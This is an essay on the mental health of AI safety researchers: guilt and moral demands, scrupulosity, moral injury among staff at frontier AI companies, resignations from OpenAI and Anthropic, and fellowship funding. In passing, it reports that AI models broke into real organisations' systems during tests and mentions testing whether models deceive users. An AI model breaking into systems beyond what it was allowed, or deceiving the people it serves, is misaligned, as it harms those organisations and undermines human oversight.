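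These corrections do not refute the moral principle. Singer had already conceded that people who wear themselves out are less effective, but replied that they should still prevent as much suffering as they can. A researcher who accepts this may rest only as much as she needs to stay productive. She would struggle to justify learning the oboe, and even more to justify having a child, which could take thousands of hours.

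### Objections that don't depend on productivity

In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) argues that we have good reasons not to want to be as morally good as possible. She imagines a moral saint whose every action is as morally good as it can be. Someone who spends all their time raising money for Oxfam can't also read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve their backhand. The saint may be perfectly happy, but Wolf thinks these interests are valuable in themselves and that a life without any of them is strangely barren. She doubts that a saint who can give them all up without regret ever really loved them.

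A utilitarian could allow herself a few hobbies because they keep her useful or because her enjoyment is part of the general happiness. Wolf thinks this is a shallow way to value them. One gardener might love roses for their beauty, while another grows them to add to the general happiness and would stop if the total would be higher without them. The second gardener has "one thought too many", a phrase Wolf borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams.

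Wolf thinks it would be absurd to deny that Mother Teresa was morally better than Katharine Hepburn. She also accepts that any happiness a utilitarian would gain from a fuller life is tiny compared with the good they could do for the sick and starving. But she concludes that morality shouldn't be our only guide to how to live, so a person can have good reason to do something other than what is morally best.

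Real saints may be less single-minded than Wolf's. Adams (1984) points out in *Saints* that Albert Schweitzer kept a piano at his mission in Africa and played it before he realised that this would help him raise money. Adams thinks saints have time for such things because they trust God to meet needs that they can't meet themselves. A researcher without religious faith lacks that trust, but Schweitzer is still a useful counterexample for anyone who thinks that good people have to justify every hour.

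Williams made a different objection in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. He argued that utilitarianism attacks a person's integrity, by which he meant the connection between her actions and the convictions she most identifies with. A utilitarian has to abandon even her central commitments whenever doing so would increase total utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to explain how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and projects.

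Williams also doubted that every loss can be made good. He describes a landowner who is about to lose an avenue of lime trees to a motorway and asks for a penny in compensation, because no amount would be enough. Someone who badly wants a child may feel the same way when a colleague mentions how much research she could do instead. But Williams's argument doesn't always favour shorter hours. If preventing extinction is what a researcher cares about most, long hours may express her integrity, and she may find pressure to take up a hobby intrusive.

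A third objection is that morality lets people give extra weight to their own lives. Singer attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher John Arthur, who held that we may favour our own interests simply because they are ours. The lives-per-hour figure is a problem for this view because the extra weight would have to be very large. Three hours is about 1/156,000 of the waking time in an 80-year life. If working those hours would save 0.3 lives, Ruth would have to count her own interests about 47,000 times as heavily as a stranger's to justify taking that time off.

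A limit on a person's total sacrifice works better, because it stays the same as the stakes grow. Giving What We Can's pledge to donate at least 10% of one's income sets such a target for money. By the same standard, someone who has taken a difficult job at reduced pay may already have done her share.

Singer replies that if everyone gave £5, the refugees would have enough and nobody would have to give more, but since most people give nothing, those who are willing have to give more than their fair share. He also rejects Arthur's view because he thinks moral judgements have to be impartial. It may usually be best for people to look after their own lives first, but he regards this as a rule of convenience that mass starvation overrides. He thinks that if his conclusion clashes with how most people live, that counts against how they live.

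Singer's pond example supports his principle up to a point. Someone who has already pulled five drowning children out of a pond can't reasonably ignore a sixth because she has done her share. But such rescues are rare and brief, whereas Singer's principle, applied to AI safety, would govern every hour for decades. A limit on what a person must give over a lifetime, which allows for more in an emergency, fits most people's judgements about both cases, though its defenders still have to say where the limit lies.

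Even someone who fully accepts Singer's principle needn't feel guilty about a well-chosen evening off. Williams argues in *Against Utilitarianism* that there is something confused about a utilitarian who does what her theory recommends and then feels that she has done wrong. If Ruth has good reason to think that stopping at six is best for her work, then by her own theory she is right to stop, and her guilt is just a further harm.

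### High standards, guilt and scrupulosity

Suppose Ruth notices on Friday evening that she left a minor test out of a report. If she has high standards, she may be annoyed, make a note to add it on Monday and enjoy her weekend. She cares about getting things right and enjoys finishing good work.

A researcher who promised a colleague she would run a test and didn't may feel ordinary guilt, which she can relieve by apologising and running it. Guilt about resting is harder to relieve, because she hasn't broken a promise to anyone and no amount of extra work would make amends. Greenberg compares guilt to a smoke detector that goes off when we think we have broken a moral standard. He told 80,000 Hours that the useful question is whether we really have. Few people who feel guilty for not working 80 hours a week believe that everyone who could help should work that much.

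Scrupulosity is an obsessive fear of moral failure, and its clinical form is a type of obsessive-compulsive disorder. If Ruth has scrupulosity, she can't stop wondering whether the missing test will lead to someone's death. She rereads the report a dozen times, confesses to her manager again after he has told her it doesn't matter, and asks friends whether she is a bad person. Each answer calms her for a few minutes before the doubt returns. Clinicians look for obsessions or rituals that take more than about an hour a day, cause serious distress or interfere with ordinary life. The lives-per-hour calculation could easily become a ritual, because she can always run it again with slightly different numbers.

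The established treatment is exposure and response prevention, a form of exposure therapy that targets the rituals. It is sometimes combined with an antidepressant that acts on serotonin. Ruth and her therapist would list situations that trigger the fear and start with one she can manage. She might leave work at six with a task unfinished, let herself think that leaving could be wrong, and resist the urge to calculate the consequences or ask for reassurance.

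The therapist doesn't have to decide whether Singer is right. Therapists who treat religious patients sometimes ask clergy what the faith actually requires, so that they can treat the rituals without challenging the religion. Ruth might similarly ask conscientious colleagues she admires how they spend their weekends, but only once. More moral philosophy is unlikely to help while she is using it to look for certainty.

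### Working hard to be admired

People may also work long hours to win respect. Greenberg has noticed that people in a community that values doing good can end up competing over who works hardest, sometimes past the point where anyone admires it. Rodriguez had believed that she wanted to work harder purely for impact, but realised that she also wanted her manager and others to think well of her.

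AI safety seems especially vulnerable to competition for status through long hours. Nobody can see who has reduced the risk of extinction, so colleagues judge each other by signs of long hours, such as answering messages at midnight. If everyone tries to work five hours more than the average, the average rises and nobody gains status.

Rodriguez also connected her guilt with a feeling that she was special, perhaps one of the few people who could make a difference. She now thinks she is playing a modest part, and that a few extra hours this week won't decide the future. Greenberg likes to feel special too, and thinks the feeling gives some people the confidence to attempt something great. But he warned that people can start to behave like three rescuers who knock one another over because each wants to be the one who saves a drowning child.

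### The community's own answers

Effective altruists have written a good deal about guilt, and the best-known work is probably *Replacing Guilt*, a series of essays by Nate Soares of MIRI. He wants readers to feel that they are still worthwhile people if they stop working before they are exhausted. He asks them to set aside everything they think they "should" do and see what they still care about. Someone who still wants to prevent a catastrophe after doing this has a motive that doesn't depend on guilt.

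Soares treats guilt as a threat, which works only if it stops people from doing what they would feel guilty about. If a researcher feels guilty about watching videos every night, the threat has already failed. He suggests she find out what triggers the habit and experiment with changing it. He also says effort is a drawback and earns no credit in itself, because outcomes are what matter in the end. This is liberating for someone who has confused exhaustion with virtue, but it could be harsh for someone who expects the world to end whatever she does.

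Julia Wise, who has worked on the welfare of the effective altruism community for years, gives a simpler answer in her 2019 essay "You have more than one goal, and that's fine". She wants to improve the world, but she also wants to be a good parent and a good friend. If she gives money to a friend's fundraiser, she does it for the friendship, and it doesn't matter that another charity would use the money better. She weighs costs and benefits when she is trying to improve the world, but not in every part of her life.

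Another essay, "Desperation Hamster Wheels" (2021), is about people who chase impact to stop feeling inadequate. When success doesn't get rid of the feeling, they conclude they need more success, and they work harder. A manager who praises such a person only for her results may make this worse.

Greenberg borrows the distinction between "dirty fuel" and "clean fuel" from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. People who run on dirty fuel get things done by being harsh with themselves. This often works, which makes them afraid to stop, but it is painful and may end in burnout. Clean fuel includes curiosity, enjoyment, rewards and the company of a collaborator. Greenberg doesn't think anyone can switch all at once, so he recommends trying other motives on small tasks where failure wouldn't matter much.

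He also recommends working out what one values for its own sake and balancing those things. People tend to feel a value more strongly when they have neglected it for a long time, and he thinks this is one cause of burnout. Rodriguez found that she had to grieve for the part of her that wanted to work 80 hours a week before she could accept that she wanted to be a mother.

Rodriguez objected that what she values and what she ought to do may be different. Greenberg replied that he doesn't believe in objective moral truths and that "should" means nothing to him unless it refers to some goal. He acknowledged that many philosophers disagree. Someone who shares Singer's view can reject Greenberg's philosophy and still take his psychological warning seriously, because ignoring what they care about is likely to hurt them even if morality requires the sacrifice.

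### Does rest have to pay for itself?

The most common defence of rest in the field is that it makes people more effective. Hannah Boettcher, a clinical psychologist, told 80,000 Hours that she herself struggles with the belief that "if there is capacity left on the table, there has been a moral error". Rodriguez feels the same way when she ends a working day with energy to spare. Boettcher's first answer is that people who put all their recovered energy into work are always close to exhaustion, so they are more likely to burn out and need a long break.

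The argument that rest makes researchers more productive can persuade people who would reject any other, and it is often true. But it justifies a researcher's rest only if her work benefits. If she read that call-centre agents' output rises almost in proportion to the length of their workday, she would have to reconsider her weekends. A holiday that didn't make her more productive would look like a waste. Short timelines worsen the problem by weakening this justification for rest just as she becomes more frightened.

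It can also make people less honest with themselves. Greenberg thinks that people who must justify everything by its usefulness are under great pressure to invent uses for things they want anyway. They may say they see their friends to be more effective, when they really do it out of love. Rodriguez noted that some people in the community distrust talk of sustainability because they suspect it is an excuse for self-indulgence. People who admit they want a free evening for its own sake have less need for such an excuse.

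Boettcher's second answer doesn't depend on output. She thinks that constantly feeling insufficient is needlessly painful, and that people deserve compassion because they suffer for reasons they didn't choose. She also asks clients to separate their performance from their worth. A researcher can then use evidence about productivity to set her working hours without treating it as a measure of her worth.

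### Does effective altruism harm mental health?

Some people blame effective altruism itself for much of this guilt. One critic inside the movement argues that its introductory material holds up maximisation, or doing the most good possible, as an ideal that almost nobody can live by. In an introductory reading group, the critic saw students who didn't yet have careers trying to justify why they weren't doing more. People who want to work in AI safety often wonder whether they should leave a job to a hypothetical applicant who is cleverer and more committed. Boettcher has noticed a similar habit among effective altruists, who learn to ask how a project falls short and what would be better, and can easily start asking the same questions about themselves.

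The main evidence on the other side comes from effective altruism's general survey in 2022, which asked people how the movement had affected their mental health. Most reported a neutral or positive effect, though some said their mental health had got worse as a result. The answers differed little between causes or between more and less committed members. A sense of purpose and a group of friends who share it could plausibly explain the benefit. But people harmed by the movement may have left before the survey, so the results probably make its effect look better than it is.

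Anxious or guilt-prone people may also be more likely to join. Greenberg says he has been a worrier all his life, and the same critic suggests that the movement attracts people looking for purpose and belonging. If 20% of the public were prone to anxiety, and such people were three times as likely as others to become effective altruists, they would make up 43% of the movement even if it had no effect on anyone's mental health.

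Both explanations could be true. A student who already feels that she is never good enough might be drawn to a philosophy that takes moral failure seriously, then learn from it to measure her failings by the lives she could have saved each hour. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to measure people's anxiety and guilt before they encountered the movement and again a year or two later, including those who left. Without waiting for that study, organisers of introductory courses could teach the objections to Singer in the same week as the pond argument, while the students most likely to take his conclusion as a personal accusation are still attending.

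## What happens to staff who think their own company is doing harm?

Some people at frontier AI companies fear that doing their jobs well makes a catastrophe more likely. This differs from the guilt of a researcher who takes an evening off and thinks she is doing too little good. Better rest won't resolve the fear, and neither will a less demanding moral theory, since even undemanding theories forbid helping to kill people. Psychologists who work with soldiers and nurses have studied the damage that can follow when people believe they have taken part in a serious wrong.

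### Moral injury and moral distress

Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans in Boston, described moral injury in *Achilles in Vietnam* (1994). Many of his patients were still tormented by what their own commanders had done. He defined moral injury as what follows when someone with legitimate authority betrays what is right in a high-stakes situation.

In *Moral Injury and Moral Repair in War Veterans* (2009), Brett Litz and colleagues concentrated on people's own conduct. Their definition of moral injury covers doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that violate one's deeply held moral beliefs. They also proposed an explanation for why the harm lasts. A soldier who has shot a civilian tries to explain to himself why he did it. If he blames the circumstances, such as having two seconds to decide, his distress may fade. If he concludes that he is a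 bad person, he feels ashamed and avoids other people because he expects them to condemn him. He then never hears from anyone who might forgive him or judge him more fairly, so he becomes more convinced that he is bad.

Staff tend to feel differently when they act wrongly themselves than when their leaders let them down. Suppose Ruth, a safety evaluator at a frontier AI company, signs a report that plays down a dangerous result because her manager wants to release the model on Friday. She may feel guilt or shame. Suppose instead that she reports the result honestly, but the chief executive releases the model anyway, after promising staff he would delay in such a case. She is then more likely to feel anger and to stop trusting people in charge.

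Post-traumatic stress disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis that requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Patients relive the event, avoid reminders of it and stay on guard. Moral injury is not a diagnosis, and a person can have it without having been in danger. Some people have both, but a soldier who survives an ambush may have post-traumatic stress without thinking he did anything wrong, and a drone operator may have a moral injury from a strike he ordered from an office.

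Moral distress is a related idea from nursing. The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced it in 1984 for situations in which a nurse knows the right thing to do but her institution makes doing it almost impossible. The distress can end when the obstacle goes away, while moral injury may continue for years after someone leaves the job. Specialists disagree about the boundary between the two, and some regard moral injury as the severe end of the same scale.

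The Moral Injury Events Scale, which a team led by William Nash published in 2013, has nine statements that people rate from strong disagreement to strong agreement. One is "I feel betrayed by leaders who I once trusted". Others concern the person's own acts and what they saw others do. The scale mixes up events with reactions to them, so Litz and others later developed the Moral Injury Outcome Scale, whose 14 items measure shame and loss of trust after an event. Hospitals often measure moral distress with a list of 27 situations. Staff rate each from 0 to 4 for how often it happens and from 0 to 4 for how much it upsets them:

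score = sum of (frequency × distress)

The maximum score is 27 × 16, or 432. If Ruth often has to rush her tests (3) and finds it moderately upsetting (2), that adds 6 points. If a release went ahead once despite a failed test (1) and upset her as much as anything could (4), that adds 4. The scale therefore detects recurring problems well, but it could give a low score to someone whose moral injury came from a single decision.

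No study has measured moral injury in the staff of AI companies, so applying the idea to them is an interpretation. The idea fits imperfectly because a researcher who fears that her work will help to cause human extinction may turn out to have harmed nobody, whereas a soldier knows whom he shot. She can also resign, which a conscript can't. Many of her colleagues believe that the same work makes the world safer, so doing it doesn't violate their moral beliefs.

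### How a safety job can come to feel like part of the danger

Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone joins an AI company to prevent it. Her research makes the company's models more reliable, so customers buy more of them and the company can afford to train stronger ones. Her presence also reassures outsiders, who assume that a company with a serious safety team is careful. This may not trouble her as long as she trusts the company to slow down when it has to. But if the company weakens the promise she was relying on, and her managers listen sympathetically to her objections without changing course, she is doing the same work for a purpose she no longer believes in.

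Daniel Kokotajlo, who did governance research at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, kept hearing that the company should first gain a great deal of power, then use its power and credibility to do good, for example by getting sound regulation passed. It would gain that power by building the technology it considered dangerous. He calls this reasoning "moral debt". His account appears in Chinese in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* ("Why are top AI researchers starting to defect from their own companies?") (Huxiu, 2026).

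A company that does harm now and plans to make up for it later may never do so. Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that it abandons its good intentions or loses the opportunity to act on them. If it plans to do the good in five years, the chance that it will is 0.85⁵, or 44%, so the good must be worth about 2.3 times the harm just to balance it on average. If the company postpones by another two years, the chance falls to 32% and the good must be worth about 3.1 times the harm. The 15% is invented, but an employee can ask how often her company has already postponed.

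### The OpenAI departures of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind", sometimes struggling to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received its 20%.

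Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right, and that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike went to Anthropic to continue the same research, so he was still willing to work inside an AI company after losing confidence in OpenAI.

Kokotajlo had resigned in April. He told the news site Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle very powerful AI responsibly. According to Huxiu, he had tried to change things from inside and found that the leaders were good at listening carefully, saying they agreed, and then doing nothing. This may be harder to cope with than a refusal, because the employee has nobody to argue with and may take months to notice that nothing has changed.

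Leike and Kokotajlo both described broken trust in people with authority, which is what Shay wrote about. Their statements are evidence about the events but not about their health, since someone can resign in anger over a betrayal without becoming unwell.

### The departures of February 2026

In February 2026, Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that researchers responsible for safety guardrails had publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in his farewell letter that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said he had seen this in himself as well as in the organisation. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, says that he left to pursue a poetry degree. (Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic.)

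The economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI that week over its decision to test advertising in ChatGPT. She wrote in the *New York Times* that she had hoped to help the company get ahead of the problems AI would create, but now thought it had stopped asking the questions she had joined to answer. As in her case, staff can lose faith in their company over ordinary commercial decisions as well as over the risk of extinction.

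Anthropic weakened one of its best-known commitments in the same month. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that the company removed its pledge to halt the development of its models if it couldn't control their risks. The company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe overall. The argument may be correct, but an employee who had joined because of the pledge would still have lost the assurance that made her comfortable working there.

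### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a thread that *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces in full. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but believed no one else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". He asked researchers still at the companies whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

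Coxon worked not on safety but on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and his job was to make models more capable. Huxiu says that at first the work felt much like other mathematical research, and that he thought he could leave the strategic questions to others. He became frightened when he considered what the next models might be able to do. He made up his mind after talking with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year's plans, because some of those involved no longer expected governments to regulate in time. He planned to stop taking part, resign, and probably tell everyone, but had no idea what would come after that.

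According to The Straits Times, Coxon considers Anthropic's efforts genuine but thinks no company can responsibly build superhuman AI without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. His account is therefore more about refusing to take part than about betrayal. He was at Anthropic for only a few months, though accounts differ on whether he joined in May or July.

Neither company responded at first. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic later told CBS it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", while OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets. Senior colleagues were more open, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, and said the company was trying its best but had no plan clearly on track to solve the problem. *Anthropic researcher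 resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, as writing in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A few hours before Coxon's post, OpenAI research vice-president Aidan Clark had publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

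Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In an essay published on 12 September, he called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his view that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that Altman promised the same. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

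These steps suggest that objections can sometimes lead to change, but they don't show that Coxon caused it. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had already signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow AI development, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into real organisations' systems during tests that summer. Someone who shares Coxon's fears might find the pause inadequate, since a company can stop releasing models and still train stronger ones.

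### Eight former employees

In October 2026 *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to Huxiu, they knew about the dangers when they joined, and some joined because of them, but they later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Their reasons for leaving included military contracts and the hope of studying unemployment more effectively from outside, so they didn't all leave over the risk of extinction.

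Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, where he worked on superalignment, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. He thought OpenAI talked up AI's benefits and so had reason to play down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised the risks but needed to believe that its competitors were worse. Both companies concluded that they should build more powerful AI. Coxon said an employee at Anthropic could tell a colleague that he was about to push the world towards destruction, have a friendly conversation about it, and hang up.

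David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, published his own account in *The Atlantic* that month. He argued that AI companies should operate like nuclear power plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Huxiu adds that he had worked on the safety reports for twelve major releases, and that he and his colleagues went from one release to the next with little time to consider fundamental changes. Overwork and moral distress can reinforce each other in such a job, because exhausted people have less energy to object and are then troubled by having stayed silent.

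These accounts show how employees can lose trust, but not how many do, because staff who leave for a better salary rarely write publicly about why they left.

### Silence imposed by contract

Personal loyalty and legal agreements can make it hard for former employees to talk about what happened. In May 2024 Vox obtained OpenAI's exit documents, which asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the equity made up most of his family's wealth, and he eventually kept it.

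Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then told former employees it would not enforce the non-criticism terms, except where they bound both sides. Vox found Altman's signature on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take back equity, but the signature doesn't show whether he had read or understood the provision.

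In July 2024, people on the forum LessWrong alleged that Anthropic had made some departing staff sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, partly confirmed this. He said Anthropic had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company was removing the terms and that anyone who had signed them was free to say so.

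Secret agreements also mean that when someone leaves a safety team without explanation, colleagues can't tell why they are silent. Colleagues may suspect that the company has bought their silence, but the person may just be tired, content or private. Without a document or a statement from the person, the suspicion is unconfirmed. Nothing on record shows that frontier companies in general still trade equity for silence.

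In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for broader protection in an open letter (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). They wanted companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with outsiders. California has since passed SB 53, which protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so a pretraining researcher may fall outside it, and it doesn't protect someone who posts a complaint online.

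Some secrecy is reasonable, because a company shouldn't let evaluators publish instructions for making a weapon or details of an unfixed security flaw. But secrecy adds to the strain. According to Litz and colleagues, people recover partly by telling someone what happened and finding that the listener doesn't reject them. If Ruth isn't sure what she's allowed to tell her partner or her therapist, she may tell them nothing and be left alone with her harshest judgement of herself.

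### Reasons to stay

The usual case for staying is that insiders have influence. Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards for everyone. In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says this works far better if the company is at the frontier, and points to costly choices such as its strict safeguards against biological weapons. Individual researchers can have influence too. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of highly sought-after scientists who challenge executives and shape company policy.

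Kokotajlo's experience suggests that this can go wrong when an employee mistakes being heard for having influence. The scientists in the Axios newsletter are also unusually hard to replace, so a junior evaluator's objections may not carry the same weight. Ruth could ask herself which decision in the past year would have gone differently without her. If she can't think of one, influence probably isn't a good reason for her to stay, though she may have others.

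Others stay because they think somebody worse would take the job. In his book with Smart, Williams gave the example of George, a chemist who needs work but opposes chemical warfare. A colleague offers him a post at a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. A utilitarian will probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions, as distinct from other people's.

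Even if Williams is wrong, the argument favours staying only if Ruth's replacement would be noticeably worse. Almost anyone can also make it, since each company can point to less responsible competitors, and if they all rely on it, they all continue.

Access to models is a stronger reason, at least for some research. The companies have models they haven't released, and a researcher who wants to know whether the most capable one deceives its users needs to test it. An independent researcher may have to use an older or weaker one. This advantage will shrink if Anthropic and OpenAI keep their promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, has founded an organisation called AVERI to audit AI companies from outside, because he doesn't think they should assess themselves.

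### Reasons to leave

Someone may resign because she doesn't want to be complicit, whatever happens after she leaves. This reason is stronger in some jobs than in others. A pretraining researcher directly makes models more capable, while a safety evaluator contributes less directly and her work may prevent more harm than it causes. Resigning also doesn't undo her past work, so a defender of staying could say that she would be keeping her hands clean at other people's expense. Williams would reply that refusing to do something terrible isn't mere fussiness.

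Another reason is that her good name makes the company look safer than it is. Regulators, customers and new recruits may trust a company because people like her work there. She can reduce this effect by criticising the company openly, as Hubinger and Marks did, but candour can also improve a company's reputation. paddo argues that Amodei lost nothing by agreeing with Coxon, and that doing so let him keep control. That suspicion was fair in September but is less convincing now that Anthropic has held back new models from general release. Newton similarly says that Anthropic's sense of doom more often attracts talented people and gives them purpose than drives them away.

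Self-deception is harder to rule out. An employee with a large salary, unvested shares and most of her friends in the same building has strong motives to conclude she should stay. She may lower her standards a little after each broken promise without noticing how far they have moved. People who leave have motives of their own, such as relief from discomfort or admiration from friends who dislike AI companies. Coxon had a financial reason to stay, since he left two months before his first equity would have vested, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. His decision to leave anyway is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right.

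Ruth can protect herself a little by writing down now what would make her resign, for example if the company releases a model despite a failed test it had promised to respect. She should give a copy to a friend who doesn't work there. If something like that happens and she stays, she will at least have to explain to the friend why it doesn't count.

### What each choice costs

People who stay may face repeated moral distress, because each release raises the same conflict. They may cope by avoiding the subject or becoming cynical, which a manager may mistake for burnout and respond to by offering a holiday. Staying can also be comforting. Coxon told *New York Magazine* that working at a lab is one way to cope with feeling powerless, since a person who watches the next model being trained at least feels involved. Like compulsive news reading, this may make people less afraid without making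 them any safer.

Speaking openly while staying at the company might ease the strain on employees because they no longer have to hide what they believe, or it might add to the strain if friends keep asking why they still work there. Nobody has compared employees who speak out with those who keep quiet.

Staff who leave lose money, colleagues and inside knowledge of what is happening. According to Huxiu, one researcher told Kokotajlo that he was nothing now and asked who would protect him. Someone who has organised her life around preventing a catastrophe may also find it painful to learn about new models from the newspapers. If she blames herself for past work, resigning may not relieve her, because the models she helped to build will still be in use.

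Those who leave publicly may become targets. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) says that many people made Coxon a scapegoat and scrutinized his account data and personal details. Lambert considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks Coxon acted in good faith. A column in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon's warning left the public anxious and unsure what to do. That is a fair criticism of the message, since his thread ended by appealing to researchers at the companies and suggested nothing the public could do.

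Safety researchers at the companies also face criticism from people who share their fears. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing jobs at OpenAI. It kept listing safety roles there because it thought people in them could do good. An employee who follows such a debate sees people she respects argue about whether anyone should do her job. If she is confident in her choice, she may feel misunderstood or angry, but this isn't moral injury, because she hasn't violated her own beliefs. If she already has doubts, the criticism may confirm her worst view of herself.

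Ruth may respond by spending time only with colleagues. Lambert says that he and his friends outside the companies find many lab employees out of touch, especially at Anthropic, and that these employees work with "a religious energy". Harsh criticism from outside could make this worse, because people who expect contempt have less reason to leave their own circle. They then lose touch with anyone who might notice that they are deceiving themselves. A friend who disapproves of Ruth's job would do better to ask what would make her leave it, and to keep inviting her to dinner whatever she answers.

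## What do isolation and insecure funding do to independent and early-career researchers?

Ruth can object to her company's decisions because it employs her. Many newer researchers have no employer and have to convince strangers to fund them every few months. Some work alone in a city where nobody else thinks about AI safety, while others share a house in Berkeley, California, with people who think about it almost all the time.

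### One path into the field

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a well-known fellowship for people who want to do technical safety research. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round, and MATS made offers to roughly 120 of them, or 5.5%. Older figures conflict. Ryan Kidd, who runs the programme, once put the rate at about 15%, while another researcher recalled about 3% for 2023, but they may have had different rounds in mind.

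Nadia can't easily judge her own chances. For experimental projects, MATS based 50% of each applicant's score on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. It then multiplied the research mark by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was far removed from the chosen project. If that applied to Nadia and she earned 80 out of 100 on everything, her total would be 64, while someone with the same marks and directly relevant experience would get 80.

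Applying also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged 22 hours on a MATS application. If everyone spent that long, applicants would together spend 400 hours for every offer, though most drop out at an early stage and spend less. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship, has shortened its main form to take under an hour because it recognised that time was a large part of the burden of applying.

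Nadia gets in, and for 12 weeks she has a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals, a mentor and a research manager. She doesn't know whether her project will produce anything in that time. In 2024, when the main programme lasted ten weeks, fellows typically felt they had only just built up momentum when it ended.

MATS says that about 75% of fellows continue to the next stage, a fully funded extension that now lasts six to 12 months. The extension used to be much less secure. In spring 2024 it lasted four months, and fellows had to find their own money, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. MATS accepted 72% of the 50 fellows who applied that time. The quarter who don't continue now may include people who left for a job as well as people MATS turned down, so the current 75% isn't an acceptance rate.

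Near the end of the extension, Nadia has to find something else. Sixteen fellows answered an exit survey in 2024, and at least 60% worried about their technical readiness, which direction to take and competition for a small number of jobs. Between 30% and 50% raised concerns about money and stability. Leading companies seemed to want three to five years of engineering experience, which a fellowship can't provide.

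She decides to apply for a six-month grant to work independently. If the funder takes three months to decide, she can apply halfway through the extension, when she has few results to show, or wait until she has a paper and live on savings until she hears back. If she wins the grant, she faces the same choice three months into it. With an 80% chance of success on each of four applications, she has a 41% chance of winning all four.

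A researcher who commented on Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* described leaving a job, spending four months learning and working on a project at AI Safety Camp, which matches newcomers with mentors, and then doing two stages of MATS. About a year of independent research followed, with roughly eight and a half months of funding left. That is a successful start by the standards of the field, but the remaining funding is too short to support a commitment such as a two-year lease.

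### How many people live like this?

About 20 research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, according to *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), a post from people who run such programmes. The figure is a forecast of places rather than a count of participants, and it comes from a separate projection that combined public and private information with trends up to late 2024.

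The figure counts places over a whole year, so it can't be compared directly with the estimated 1,100 people working full-time in the field at any one time. If every place were full-time and lasted three months, the 2,250 places would equal about 560 full-time jobs. Many are part-time, so the true equivalent is smaller. One person can also fill two places in a year.

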